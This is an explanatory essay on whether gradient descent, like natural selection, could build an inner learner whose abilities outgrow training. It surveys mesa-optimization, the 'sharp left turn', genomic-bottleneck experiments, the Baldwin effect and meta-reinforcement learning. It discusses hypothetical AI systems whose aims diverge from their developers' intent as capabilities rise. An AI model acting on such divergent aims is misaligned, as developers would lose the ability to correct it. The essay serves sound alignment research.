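# Evolution, brains and AI training: could gradient descent produce a system that learns most of what it knows after training?

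## The argument from evolution to AI training

Natural selection shaped the human brain, but people learn algebra, farming and rocket design within their own lifetimes rather than inheriting them genetically. Several writers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, have compared this history to AI training. Developers make today's AI systems with gradient descent, an automatic search that, like selection, shapes a system from outside through many small changes. The writers argue that because selection produced brains that acquire most of what they know after birth, gradient descent might produce a system that acquires most of what it knows after training. Such a system's abilities could then grow well past anything its developers had trained or checked, while its alignment with their intentions stayed roughly where training had left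 it.

### Two levels in each case

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, uses a program that plays Pac-Man to explain the comparison. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the breadth of human ability.) The inner level is the player, which takes in pixels and outputs moves. The outer level is a learning algorithm, which repeatedly edits the player in ways that tend to raise its score. In biology, the inner level is the brain, which takes in sensory signals and outputs motor commands, and the outer level is natural selection, which edits the brain through the genome. The slow search at the outer level is the *outer process*.

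An *inner learner* is a product of an outer process that goes on to acquire knowledge without further help from that process, using a procedure the process found. Not all products of outer processes learn. A Pac-Man player may have only fixed reflexes, and a plant mostly relies on responses that natural selection settled long ago. Humans are the standard example of inner learners. As Byrnes points out, a person faced with a hard question doesn't need to wait several generations for a descendant who can answer it.

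Writers on alignment usually say that selection optimises *inclusive genetic fitness*, an organism's success at passing on its genes, including copies passed on through relatives. This is an approximation, and a reader objected to it in the comments under Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), one of the main statements of the argument. Geneticists nearly always work with relative fitness. If one genotype multiplies by 1.2 each generation and another by 1.5, the first makes up a shrinking share of the population although its numbers grow. Selection can also fail to raise a population's average fitness, for instance when a genotype's success depends on how common it is. So selection has nothing quite like the fixed score a programmer writes down. The two-level picture still holds, since it requires only that one process shape the other, but the claim that humans have "departed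 from evolution's objective" is less precise than it sounds.

### Gradient descent, weights and activations

A neural network is a long calculation that takes in numbers encoding an image or a sentence, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs other numbers. The *weights* are the multipliers, which training adjusts and which persist from one use to the next. The *activations* are the temporary values the network computes between a particular input and its output.

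Before training the weights are random and the output is noise. Cold Takes' *Supplement to Why AI alignment could be hard* describes machine learning in general as a search through candidate models for one that scores well on training data. Its simple case is a tic-tac-toe strategy: change a handful of moves at random until some new version beats the old one, then repeat. Gradient descent replaces the random changes with a calculation. In one step, the computer runs the network on some examples and works out the *loss*, a single number for how wrong the outputs were. Calculus then gives, for every weight at once, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. Finally the computer moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

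new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is its slope with respect to the weight, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose a language model reads "The capital of Peru is" and gives "Lima" a probability of 20 per cent. The step shifts the weights so that "Lima" would get a slightly higher probability next time. Training consists of a vast number of such steps, none of which is guided by a plan for the finished network. The network's machinery develops because its parts, as they accumulate, tend to lower the loss.

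The resemblance between gradient descent and natural selection has a mathematical basis. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman points out that under a handful of assumptions selection behaves, in the limit, like gradient descent, because the expected change in a trait follows the slope of fitness. He compares an animal's learning to a model quickly gaining a new skill from text in its input. Buckman does not claim that the analogy is perfect, and the mathematical likeness concerns only the direction in which each process moves, so the two processes can still produce very different things if they work on different materials.

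During *training*, gradient steps change a system's weights. *Deployment* begins when developers put the system to use, normally with the weights frozen. Byrnes illustrates the difference with a system that encounters two claims that seem to conflict: demand curves usually slope down, and many studies find that minimum wages do not cause unemployment. In training, gradient steps can revise the weights to reflect a subtler view, which the system can then build on. If the system first meets the claims in deployment, it must reconcile them in its activations, and it loses the result once that input is gone unless something stores it. A person handles both situations with the same brain, which keeps learning throughout.

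*In-context learning* is improvement at a task from material in the input, with the weights unchanged. The argument also requires the improvement to last, because a system that forgets everything between tasks cannot accumulate knowledge as a person does. *Continual learning* is the lasting acquisition of knowledge or skill after release, whether through stored notes, longer context or changes to the weights. The analogy with evolution fits badly if engineers write the procedure that keeps updating the weights after release. People would then have chosen the learning method and could inspect it, whereas the brain's learning procedure came from natural selection.

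### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Natural selection built a learner, not a store of knowledge. The genome carries the means to learn and little of what an adult knows.
2. Gradient descent can also build a learner, which acquires knowledge by a procedure that training found and nobody wrote.
3. Training pressure will favour a learner that acquires most of its knowledge in deployment over a system that already holds what it needs in its weights.
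4. Such a learner would improve much faster than the outer process improved it.
5. Its alignment would not keep pace with its abilities.

These five claims call for different kinds of evidence. The first is about biology. The second is about what training could produce, so a single convincing network would establish it. The third is about what training should be expected to produce, and it does not follow from the second. Gradient descent may be able to build a learner but still, on the tasks developers actually use, produce a system that stores the answers because that is easier. The fourth compares two speeds. The fifth makes the argument a safety concern, since a fast learner whose aims stayed as its developers intended would be a success.

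The argument needs every premise to hold, so moderate doubts about each one add up. Someone who is certain of the first two premises and gives each of the other three a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about a 34 per cent chance. Even if the conclusion is unlikely, AI could still be unsafe, because ordinary training could produce a capable, misaligned system without an inner learner.

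### An existence proof or a forecast

People who cite evolution may be making either of two claims. The weak claim is that an outer process can build an inner learner whose abilities and aims diverge widely from what the process selected for, since this happened once in human history. The strong claim is that the same history supports a forecast that gradient descent, pushed far enough, will do likewise by default. One case is enough to establish the weak claim, and differences between brains and networks cannot refute it, but the case shows only what one kind of search produced over an immense span of time. The strong claim needs a reason to think that whatever produced the human outcome is also present in AI training, and a single case cannot show which features were responsible.

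The literature moved from the weak reading towards the strong one within about three years. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is one of the most careful statements of the weak reading. Early discussions of humans and evolution had used the term "optimization daemons" for goal-seeking processes that arise inside a larger search. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace it, partly because it made the systems sound like people. They called the outer search the base optimizer. If it produces a network that itself searches through possible plans or actions for ones that score well by some internal standard, that network is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", as the opposite of "meta"). They illustrated this with evolution and the human brain. Selection favours fitness, but few people care how common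 their alleles become, and some decide to have no children. In a footnote they called the comparison "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and did not expect it to stand up to intense scrutiny. They judged that the systems of their day produced no dangerous mesa-optimizers and that nobody knew whether later ones would.

A mesa-optimizer is not the same thing as an inner learner. A chess program that looks ahead from each position is searching, yet it may know no more after a thousand games than before the first. The 2019 paper is nonetheless the source of the usual case for the third premise, through a small model of when training should hand work over to the network. Suppose an environment comes in N versions, each of which demands a completely different policy. The base optimizer has P bits of optimisation power to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the field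 of candidates. A network that can do x bits of searching for itself at run time costs f(x) of those bits to build. The remainder, P − f(x), goes into tuning fixed responses and has to be split N ways, whereas the run-time search applies in full to whichever version turns up. Each version therefore gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. Training that maximises this sum will, within its budget, keep adding run-time search for as long as one more bit of it costs fewer than N bits to build. With two versions the search has to be very cheap to earn its place. With a million it can be expensive and still pay. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as a toy model, and a good deal hangs on the assumption that the versions have nothing in common. Where tasks share facts and methods, as most real ones do, knowledge stored once in the weights serves many of them, and the pull towards run-time work weakens.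 The paper also concedes a difference from biology that bears on the same premise: selection can reach the brain only through DNA, which puts pressure on it to compress, whereas gradient descent sets each weight directly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky treated human evolution as a warning about AI in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. It came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had also supported the 2019 paper. His version of the argument supplies the timing behind premises four and five. He says the rise of modern humans took about 50,000 years, which is very fast for natural selection, and that farming began about 40,000 years into that period. Even farming did not immediately break the link between what people wanted and what spread their genes. That link broke later, during a rapid burst of technology that included contraception. Yudkowsky expects a sharp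 gain in an AI's capabilities to break many of the assumptions its alignment depends on at about the same time.

He also anticipated the reply that gradient descent differs from selection, for instance by having less of an information bottleneck. He answered that people who argue this way rely on data points that are not cases of an outer process producing general intelligence, and discount the only one that is. This answer has some force against anyone who ignores the human case altogether, but it doesn't help determine which features of that case matter. A commenter on Soares's post, who had already made the point in response to *AGI Ruin*, observed that any solution to alignment will exploit at least one way in which AI is unlike evolution. Citing the human case therefore doesn't show which plans exploit a real difference unless the similarities are first separated from the differences.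 The commenter also asked whether raising a child should count as another real example of intelligence being developed.

Soares named the forecast the "sharp left turn". He predicted that a team will at some point have an AI that generalises far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, probably with no specific training for its greatest feats, just as humans reached the Moon without having been selected for rocket engineering. He expected alignment to fail at that point because, he thought, many kinds of training can converge on the common structure of good thinking, but good aims have no such structure. He did not mean that the AI would rewrite itself to become smarter, since humans outstripped the other animals without being able to do that. He described himself as "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it".

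In a follow-up post of July 2022, Soares questioned some researchers' hope that each gradient step would bring a system a little closer to being both capable and good. That hope assumes that the gains in capability come from training. Soares expected many of them to come from elsewhere, much as a large share of modern humans' abilities comes from culture and textbooks rather than genomes. Corrections made through gradients might then come too late or act on the wrong thing. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope later stated the idea more compactly than its defenders had, as the claim that gradient descent creates some inner thing that gains capabilities much faster than gradient descent can insert them. Pope rejects the inference because he thinks the human leap in capability had causes specific to evolution. A year before Soares's post, Byrnes had argued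 that engineers would design the learning procedure themselves.

Neither of Soares's posts explains technically how a trained network would keep learning without gradient steps, a gap that commenters noticed at the time. The posts instead compare the network to people, who learn without waiting for evolution. This comparison explains less than it may seem to, because a brain changes its own connections as it learns, while a network with frozen weights has only its activations and whatever it can write down and reread. The textbooks and culture in Soares's example are also the work of many brains over many lifetimes, so they are not direct evidence of how much one learner could learn alone.

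## What the genome carries and what a brain learns

People who defend the first premise, that natural selection built a learner, usually start with the size of the genome. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair takes one of four forms and so holds at most two bits, which limits the whole genome to 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. An adult brain has some 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. At one bit per synapse, they would hold 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the capacity of the genome. Byrnes relied on a rougher form of this comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* when he wrote that people learn all, or almost all, of what they know within a lifetime.

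In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) asked instead how many bits it would take to write down the human brain's wiring. With 100 billion neurons, naming the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. Naming the targets of all 100 trillion connections takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador rounds this up to six orders of magnitude. The wiring of a small brain, however, can fit in a genome. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a complete table of which neuron connects to which needs only 302 × 302 bits, about 11 kilobytes, far less than its genome can hold. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

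Byrnes added a note to his post accepting a reader's correction that the number of synapses in a brain doesn't measure how much information is stored there. He wrote that 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing at all. Random wiring would take a vast number of bits to write down, but if it arose by chance during development, it would record nothing about the world. So the factor of 16,000 is the ratio of the most a brain could hold, at one bit per synapse, to the most a genome could hold, not the ratio of learned to inherited knowledge.

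Byrnes thought "almost all" would hold even under extremely conservative assumptions, but he didn't show the calculation. If 99.9 per cent of the brain's capacity were redundant, the remaining 12.5 gigabytes would still be 16 times the size of the genome, and only a fraction of the genome could encode knowledge in any case. The 99.9 per cent is a guess, though, and at 99.99 per cent the two would be nearly the same size. The calculation does support the weaker conclusion that the genome cannot list every synaptic connection in a human brain. It has to contribute compact rules, and experience and chance fill in the rest. How much an animal can do at birth therefore depends on how much skill those rules can produce.

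### What compact rules can produce

Zador calls this constraint the *genomic bottleneck*. A short rule can specify a great deal of wiring. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" lays out a grid of any size. A short rule can also specify a complicated network. One of Zador's examples is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game, which takes a sentence to state but an enormous amount of computation to carry out.

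In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested how much skill can pass through such a bottleneck. They used a small artificial network, representing the genome, to generate the weights of a much larger network that performed a task. Each neuron in the large network had a binary label. Given the labels of two neurons, the small network output the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produced a full set of weights. The small network had far too few parameters to store those weights individually, so it could succeed only by capturing patterns in them.

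The researchers trained the large network briefly on its task, trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one's output, and then repeated the cycle. They ran 500 cycles for handwritten digits. They then measured how well the rebuilt network performed before any further training, as a counterpart to an animal's ability at birth. The results below are for the image tasks, where guessing scores 10 per cent.

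| Task | Compression | Accuracy before learning | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In the first row, 1,973 numbers achieved most of the performance of 636,010. On the video game BeamRider, the network played almost at full strength from the first episode, even at about 3,500-fold compression. A simulated cheetah, with only 4.9-fold compression, ran nearly as well on its first attempt as it ever would. It also ran normally, whereas cheetahs trained from random weights often learned to collect the same reward by tumbling or sliding on their backs.

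These results count against inferring that an animal must learn its skills because its genome is small. Recognising digits is a fairly detailed ability, yet most of it fitted into a description hundreds of times smaller than the network. But a compact description cannot hold detail that has no pattern, and no genome can hold facts that differ from one life to the next, such as a mother's face or the vocabulary of French, so that part of the first premise seems safe.

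The compressed networks started higher, but they were not better learners. To the researchers' surprise, they improved along the same curve as networks that began from random weights. Inherited structure also did not always help with a new task. A network built from the digit "genome" learned to classify pictures of clothing somewhat more slowly than one that started from nothing, as though it had to unlearn the digits. With the colour photographs, passing on only the first two layers sped up the learning of house numbers, while passing on only the last two slowed it down, presumably because the early layers held features common to many images and the late ones held features specific to the original categories.

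The experiment falls short of biology in two ways. First, it compressed the network by a factor of hundreds or thousands, while the genome and the cortex differ by five or six orders of magnitude. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that this gap is less of a problem than it seems, because the smallest workable genome in their scheme grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, but they did not test this on anything near the size of a brain. Second, their loop copies learned weights back into the genome, which real inheritance cannot do. They acknowledge this and maintain that the net effect resembles Darwinian evolution. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what a genome could contain than about what selection would put there.

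It isn't clear that selection was pushing against the limit on how much a genome can hold. The human genome is about average in size for a mammal, and Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times larger. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because a longer genome need not carry more information. Zador also suggests that the genomic bottleneck, which gradient descent lacks, may be useful because it favours generic wiring rules that work in many settings.

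### Instincts and concepts

Zador and Byrnes start from much the same arithmetic but stress opposite things. Zador stresses how much animals can do before they have had time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, spiders are born ready to hunt, and a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months. Many animals function well after a hundred thousand seconds, which is little more than a day. He doubts that any learning algorithm, however clever, could account for this.

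Zador's best example may be the burrows of deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and layout. When mothers of one species raise the young of another, the young still dig the burrows of their biological parents, so they cannot have learned the design from the adults around them. Mice also react defensively to a looming shape, and rats avoid the smell of fox urine. Most of what insects do is innate. Zador concludes from these examples that most animal behaviour comes from programs present at birth.

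Byrnes accepts that animals have impressive instincts but denies that they are born with any knowledge "in the usual sense", meaning a web of concepts that build on one another and support prediction and planning. The fox-urine case fits his view, because a rat needs only a link between a smell and an action to avoid the smell. It can do this without knowing what a fox is, where foxes live or how to outwit one. Even the burrow could come from a chain of such links, with no picture of the finished tunnel in the mouse's brain. Byrnes allows that people are born with a bias towards noticing some kinds of pattern. He compares this to an image-recognition network whose layout makes local patterns easier to learn, but which still has to learn them.

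The strongest evidence against him comes from cases where the inborn part looks like the beginnings of a concept. When young rats first explore an open space outside the nest, their brains already map it with cells that each become active in a particular place. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys raised without ever seeing a face prefer faces the first time they see them. On some accounts, infants begin life with basic expectations, which developmental psychologists call *core knowledge*. A readiness to treat faces as a special kind of thing may be one of them.

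Both sides can use these cases because each has an inborn part and a learned part that are easy to tell apart. The rat is born able to make maps but must learn each particular map, and the infant is prepared for faces but must learn whose they are. Zador calls the inborn part a scaffold and suspects that language works the same way, with inborn circuits that let a child quickly learn the vocabulary and syntax of a particular language. So some of the disagreement is about what counts as "knowledge". Byrnes's "literally zero" goes beyond what the evidence can show and what the argument about AI requires. The first premise needs only that most of the particular things an adult knows come from experience, which is very plausible for humans.

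Selection also shapes what an animal finds easy to learn. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on newborn animals, recounts that rats readily associate a taste with later sickness, and sights and sounds with an electric shock. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) tried to produce a similar bias in fruit flies. They bred populations for dozens of generations in environments where either odour or colour was the more reliable guide to which food would taste bad. UMSL (2014), the University of Missouri–St. Louis, where Dunlap works, reported that some populations came to learn about odour better than colour and others the reverse, as the researchers' model had predicted. The flies inherited a tendency to learn more readily from one kind of cue, but still had to learn which odour or colour went with the bad food. A human brain presumably has a great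 many such tendencies, which a picture of it as a single all-purpose learner leaves out.

Zador calls humans an outlier because they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. Natural selection has shaped a vast number of nervous systems, and in most of them, including those of spiders, innate behaviour predominates. This doesn't affect the weak reading of the evolutionary argument, but it makes the strong reading harder to defend, because a claim about what an outer process tends to produce should take all of these animals into account.

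### When selection favours learning

Learning costs an animal time, and during that time it performs badly. Zador imagines two species. One is born at 98 per cent of its mature ability, and the other is born at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. If both end up equally capable, the first should win. A simple survival model from Shuvaev and colleagues shows how large the difference can be:

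p(t+1) = p(t) × [1 − α(1 − c(t))]

Here p(t) is the chance that the animal is still alive at time t, c(t) is the share of tasks it gets right, and α sets how deadly mistakes are. Suppose each step is a day and α is 0.1. After 30 days, about 94 per cent of the first species are alive. If the second species improves steadily over the month, fewer than half survive. Learning also has physical drawbacks. Among cabbage white butterflies, for instance, the better learners have fewer eggs.

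The philosopher Daniel Grimmer reaches a similar result from the other direction. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, assumes that every failure in childhood carries some chance of death. The logarithm of the chance of surviving childhood is then a sum over all its moments,

log F = Σ L(θₙ),

where θₙ is the state of the brain after n steps of learning and L is the logarithm of the chance of surviving that moment. A lineage can raise this total by starting higher, with more inborn skill, or by climbing faster, with better learning. Which of these selection favours depends on the environment. Grimmer complains that ordinary neural-network training cannot settle the matter for humans, because engineers start the network from random weights and supply the learning rule themselves, which builds one of the answers in.

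The standard explanation for why learning evolves despite its disadvantages is that the world changes. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. In simulations with small neural networks, *A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning* found that learning tends to evolve when the environment changes more often or by larger amounts. According to *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, biologists generally agree that learning helps animals cope with change, but still dispute which aspects of change matter. Learning wouldn't help if everything changed constantly, because what an animal learns has to stay true long enough to be worth the time spent learning it. Dunlap and Stephens therefore made the key variable in their model reliability, meaning how dependably a cue and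 an action lead to a given result.

A related simulation shows that learning can be useful and still be hard to evolve from scratch. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* simulated foragers that gave up feeding time in order to learn. Learning persisted under a broad range of conditions because it helped them choose better food. But in a population of random networks, learning brings no benefit at first, so the learning period may shrink towards zero and stay there. The researchers therefore fixed it at 20 episodes for the first 10,000 generations and only then let it evolve. The result suggests that selection will keep a learning period once a network can benefit from it.

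*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) describes another reason to learn, which applies even when the environment never changes. Its simulated organisms had 20 possible neural connections, each controlled by one gene. A gene could be 1 (connection present), 0 (absent) or ? (left to learning). Only one arrangement of connections was useful, and getting it partly right gave no advantage. Without learning, evolution could therefore find it only by chance, among 2²⁰ (about a million) possible arrangements.

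Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, reran the simulation and set out its details. (The Baldwin effect, named after a psychologist who proposed it in 1896, is the process by which a learned behaviour gradually becomes innate.) The population has 1,000 members, and at the start half of all genes are ?, with the rest split evenly between 1, which is always correct, and 0, which is always wrong. Each organism gets up to 1,000 random guesses at the settings of its ? connections. If it succeeds on guess g, its fitness is

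w = 1 + 19 × (1 − g/1000).

An organism born with the whole network has a fitness of 20, and one that never finds it has a fitness of 1. A single 0 makes success impossible, so only about three of the 1,000 founders can succeed. Those that succeed leave many more offspring, the 0s disappear, and organisms with fewer ?s tend to succeed sooner. None of them passes on what it learned. Learning helps because it raises the fitness of genomes that are nearly right, so fitness increases gradually near the right genome instead of only at an exact match.

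Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution never solved the problem without learning. A later commentary, *How to Shift Bias*, puts average fitness after 50 generations at about 11.6 with learning and about 1 without it. Many ?s remained in the population because fixing the last few connections in the genome barely raises fitness. An organism with five ?s needs about 32 guesses, which under the formula already gives it a fitness of 19.4 out of a maximum of 20.

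Fontanari and Santos objected that the original run had shown only that selection favours the ability to learn, "which is not exactly an extraordinary result". To find out whether the learned network ever becomes fully innate, they ran the simulation many times, each time until every member of the population was genetically identical. The fully correct genome took over in about 17 per cent of runs, after some 2,000 generations on average. They estimated the chance without learning at about one in ten million. Learning therefore made the innate solution far more likely, but in the other runs the whole population ended up with ? or 0 for at least one gene. The model has no mutation, so these outcomes are permanent, which they would not be in nature.

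They also found that the innate solution was most likely to take over when organisms had roughly 250 guesses. More guesses made learning so easy that organisms with a few ?s did almost as well as those with none, so the innate solution became less likely to take over. It is uncertain how far any of this applies to real animals. Hinton and Nowlan said that the effect matters only where evolution would otherwise lack a good path. Their organisms also start with the ability to recognise the right network, which real evolution would have had to produce first. But even though the genome in this model had a gene for every connection and the right answer never changed, selection still left some connections to be learned.

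## How an outer training loop can build a learner

Researchers can test the second premise, that gradient descent can build a learner, by training a network, freezing its weights, and checking whether it still gets better at a new task with practice. The usual way to produce such a network is *meta-learning*, which means training it on many tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. As early as 2001, Hochreiter and colleagues trained a network on a series of related prediction problems, showing it the correct answer for each step one step late. After enough training, it could still improve on new problems with its weights frozen.

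In 2016, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues) extended this to *reinforcement learning*, in which a system receives rewards for its actions instead of correct answers, and gradient steps make the actions that led to reward more likely. The two papers use nearly the same method.

### Training for reward over a whole trial

Both groups used a recurrent network, which at every step passes a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, forward to itself at the next step. The hidden state consists of activations, so it can change while the weights stay the same. Call the time the network spends on one task a *trial*. At the start of each trial the computer draws a task at random from a distribution D and clears the hidden state. At each step t the network then computes

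h_t = f_θ(h_{t−1}, x_t, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1})

a_t ~ π_θ(h_t)

where θ stands for the weights, h_t is the hidden state, x_t is what the network observes, and a_{t−1} and r_{t−1} are its previous action and the reward that followed. The function f_θ updates the hidden state, and π_θ turns it into probabilities for the next action. Training adjusts θ to maximise

J(θ) = E_{task ~ D} [r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T],

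which is the total reward over a trial of T steps, averaged over tasks. (Duan and colleagues also give later rewards slightly less weight.)

In deployment θ is fixed, and with it both functions. Only h changes, so any improvement during a trial has to come through h.

A trial can include several attempts at the same task, and the hidden state carries over from one attempt to the next. In one of Duan and colleagues' tests, the task was to find a target in a maze that stayed the same for the whole trial. The best plan is to explore on the first attempt and head straight for the target on later ones. A network trained to maximise its reward on single attempts would gain nothing from remembering the maze between attempts. Training on the total reward across the trial makes early exploration worthwhile, even though exploration itself earns no reward. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*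 (2026), a review of the field, makes the same point.

In other kinds of meta-learning, the inner loop changes weights. Grimmer describes one, MAML, in which engineers write the rule for updating the weights and the outer loop searches for starting weights from which that rule works well. The recurrent method is closer to the second premise because its outer loop must also find the learning procedure.

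### Two levers

Suppose a machine has two levers, A and B. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the machine picks the better lever at random before each trial. A player who always pulls the same lever has the better one in half of all trials, so the average reward is 0.5 per pull.

An ideal learner does better by treating each pull as a clue. If A pays, or if B fails to pay, the clue points to A. In the other two cases it points to B. Whichever lever the learner pulls, the clue is right with probability 0.9. Both levers are therefore equally informative, and the learner can simply pull the one that most of the clues favour. If q is the chance that this is the better lever, the expected reward is

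0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

| Pull | Chance of choosing the better lever (q) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.81 + ½ × 0.18 = 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972 | 0.878 |

On the second pull the learner has one clue, which is right nine times in ten. On the third it has two clues, which are both right with probability 0.81. With probability 0.18 they disagree and the learner has to guess, so the second clue brings no immediate gain. On the fourth pull the learner follows the majority of three clues, which is right if all three are (0.729) or exactly two are (0.243). Over four pulls it earns about 3.02, against 2 for a fixed choice, and with more pulls its expected reward per pull approaches 0.9.

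A network needs only one number of hidden state to do this:

h_t = h_{t−1} + c_t,

where c_t is +1 if the latest clue points to A and −1 if it points to B. It pulls A when h is positive, B when h is negative, and either when h is zero. The weights contain this counting rule, which is the same in every trial. They cannot contain the answer, because A is better in only half of the trials, and gradient steps that favoured A outright would cancel against steps that favoured B. Resetting h to zero before each pull would bring the expected reward back to 0.5 without touching a single weight.

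This problem is the easiest of the lever problems that Wang and colleagues trained networks on. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, so that it had no clues to count, its performance fell to chance. According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), if the outer training reaches its optimum, the network will mimic the ideal learner with no further change to its weights.

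### What training found in practice

Duan and colleagues tested harder versions, with up to 50 levers whose chances of paying were unrelated, and compared their network with strategies mathematicians had designed for such problems. With five levers and ten pulls, the network earned 6.7 on average, equal to the best of those strategies, while random pulling earned 5.0. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, it earned 439, while the Gittins index, a strategy proven optimal in a closely related setting, earned 464. When they trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins index's choices, it matched that strategy's performance. So the network could run a better strategy than the one reinforcement learning had found.

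Duan and colleagues saw something similar in small random worlds with ten states and five actions. With ten attempts per trial, the network beat every hand-designed method, scoring 156 against 150 for the next best. With 100 attempts, it scored 1,914, below the best alternative's 1,974. They suggest that the outer problem becomes harder as trials get longer. This could be a problem for the evolutionary argument, which needs a learner that keeps improving for a very long time.

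The procedures that training did produce could be fairly sophisticated. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the network had five pulls on a set of eleven levers. One lever gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the eleventh gave at most 1, but its exact amount showed which lever gave 5. Pulling the eleventh lever first yields 0.55 on average, less than the 1.4 expected from any other lever, but the next four pulls can then yield 5 each, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the other levers one by one until the good one turns up yields only 11 on average. The trained network pulled the informative lever first and then went straight to the good one.

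### A proposal about the prefrontal cortex

Wang and colleagues at DeepMind and University College London (2018) proposed that the brain may contain a learner of this type. In the standard theory, dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, and this signal strengthens or weakens synapses. But recordings suggest that the prefrontal cortex also keeps track of recent actions and rewards in its ongoing activity and uses them to make choices. Wang and colleagues proposed that the dopamine system slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, which becomes a fast learner itself.

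The theory assumes that the prefrontal cortex and the regions connected to it work as a recurrent network, that dopamine adjusts the synapses in that network, and that animals face series of related tasks. In six simulations, a network trained under these conditions reproduced a range of results from experiments on animals and people. The researchers kept the weights fixed during every test.

One simulation copied a classic experiment by Harlow. A monkey chooses between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hides food. It sees the same pair six times before getting a new pair. Practised monkeys have to guess the first time but choose correctly from then on. The simulated network learned to do the same with pairs of pictures, though only 14 of 50 training runs reached the top level of performance.

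Another simulation used a task in which each of two actions usually leads to its own second stage but occasionally leads to the other one. If an action leads to its unusual stage and a reward follows, a simple learner repeats the action. A learner that uses the structure of the task switches, because the other action leads to that stage more reliably. The network switched, although the algorithm that trained it was of the simple kind. The inner procedure can also be much faster than the outer one. In a task where the odds kept changing, the network adjusted its estimates at a rate several orders of magnitude above 0.00005, the rate the researchers had set for changes to its weights. Like people, it adjusted its estimates faster when the odds were less stable.

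These are simulations, and the researchers aimed to reproduce broad patterns rather than exact data. Most of the simulations treat the whole prefrontal cortex as one uniform network. NeuWrite West's *How the brain learns to learn* points out the study did not show that the brain works this way. The theory does make testable predictions. For example, disrupting dopamine signals during early training should interfere with the later ability to use a task's structure.

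If the proposal is right, it provides another biological example for the second premise, one that is in some ways closer to AI training than evolution is. The slow process changes the strengths of connections in response to reward, much as gradient descent does, and works within one lifetime. But the fast learner picks up short-lived information, such as which picture currently hides the food. The theory gives no reason to think that a person's knowledge of algebra is stored in prefrontal activity rather than in synapses. The prefrontal system is therefore a poor model for a system that would acquire *most* of its knowledge without help from the process that built it.

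### Adaptive Agent

The experiments of 2016 used small networks and simple tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) applied the same method on a far larger scale. Its system, Adaptive Agent, controls a figure in XLand, a simulated 3D world of coloured shapes, and sees the world through the figure's eyes. Each task has a goal and a set of rules about what happens when objects meet. In one task the goal is to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. The agent has to create one by bringing the right pair of objects together. Bringing the wrong pair together destroys objects it needs, and it can't see either rule.

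XLand allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, of which the team generated 25 billion for training. Each attempt at a task (a "trial") lasts 10 to 40 seconds. In training, the agent had one to six attempts at each task (together, an "episode"), and its memory carried over between attempts. The main version of the agent had 353 million parameters, and training took about five weeks, including a week for its smaller teacher network.

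The team then froze the weights and tested the agent on 1,000 new tasks. Extra attempts raised its score on more than 80 per cent of the tasks. In the black-cube task, it tried different combinations at first. Once it found the right pair, it fetched those objects more directly. With eight attempts, it scored nearly as well as a version of the agent that was trained further on the test tasks.

For the comparison with people, 100 players completed 23 practice tasks and then attempted 30 tasks that the researchers had written by hand. Because players would remember a task from an earlier run, each player got only one run at each task, with one, two, three, five or eight attempts. Both the players and the agent improved with more attempts. On most tasks the agent improved at least as steeply as the players, especially over the first few attempts.

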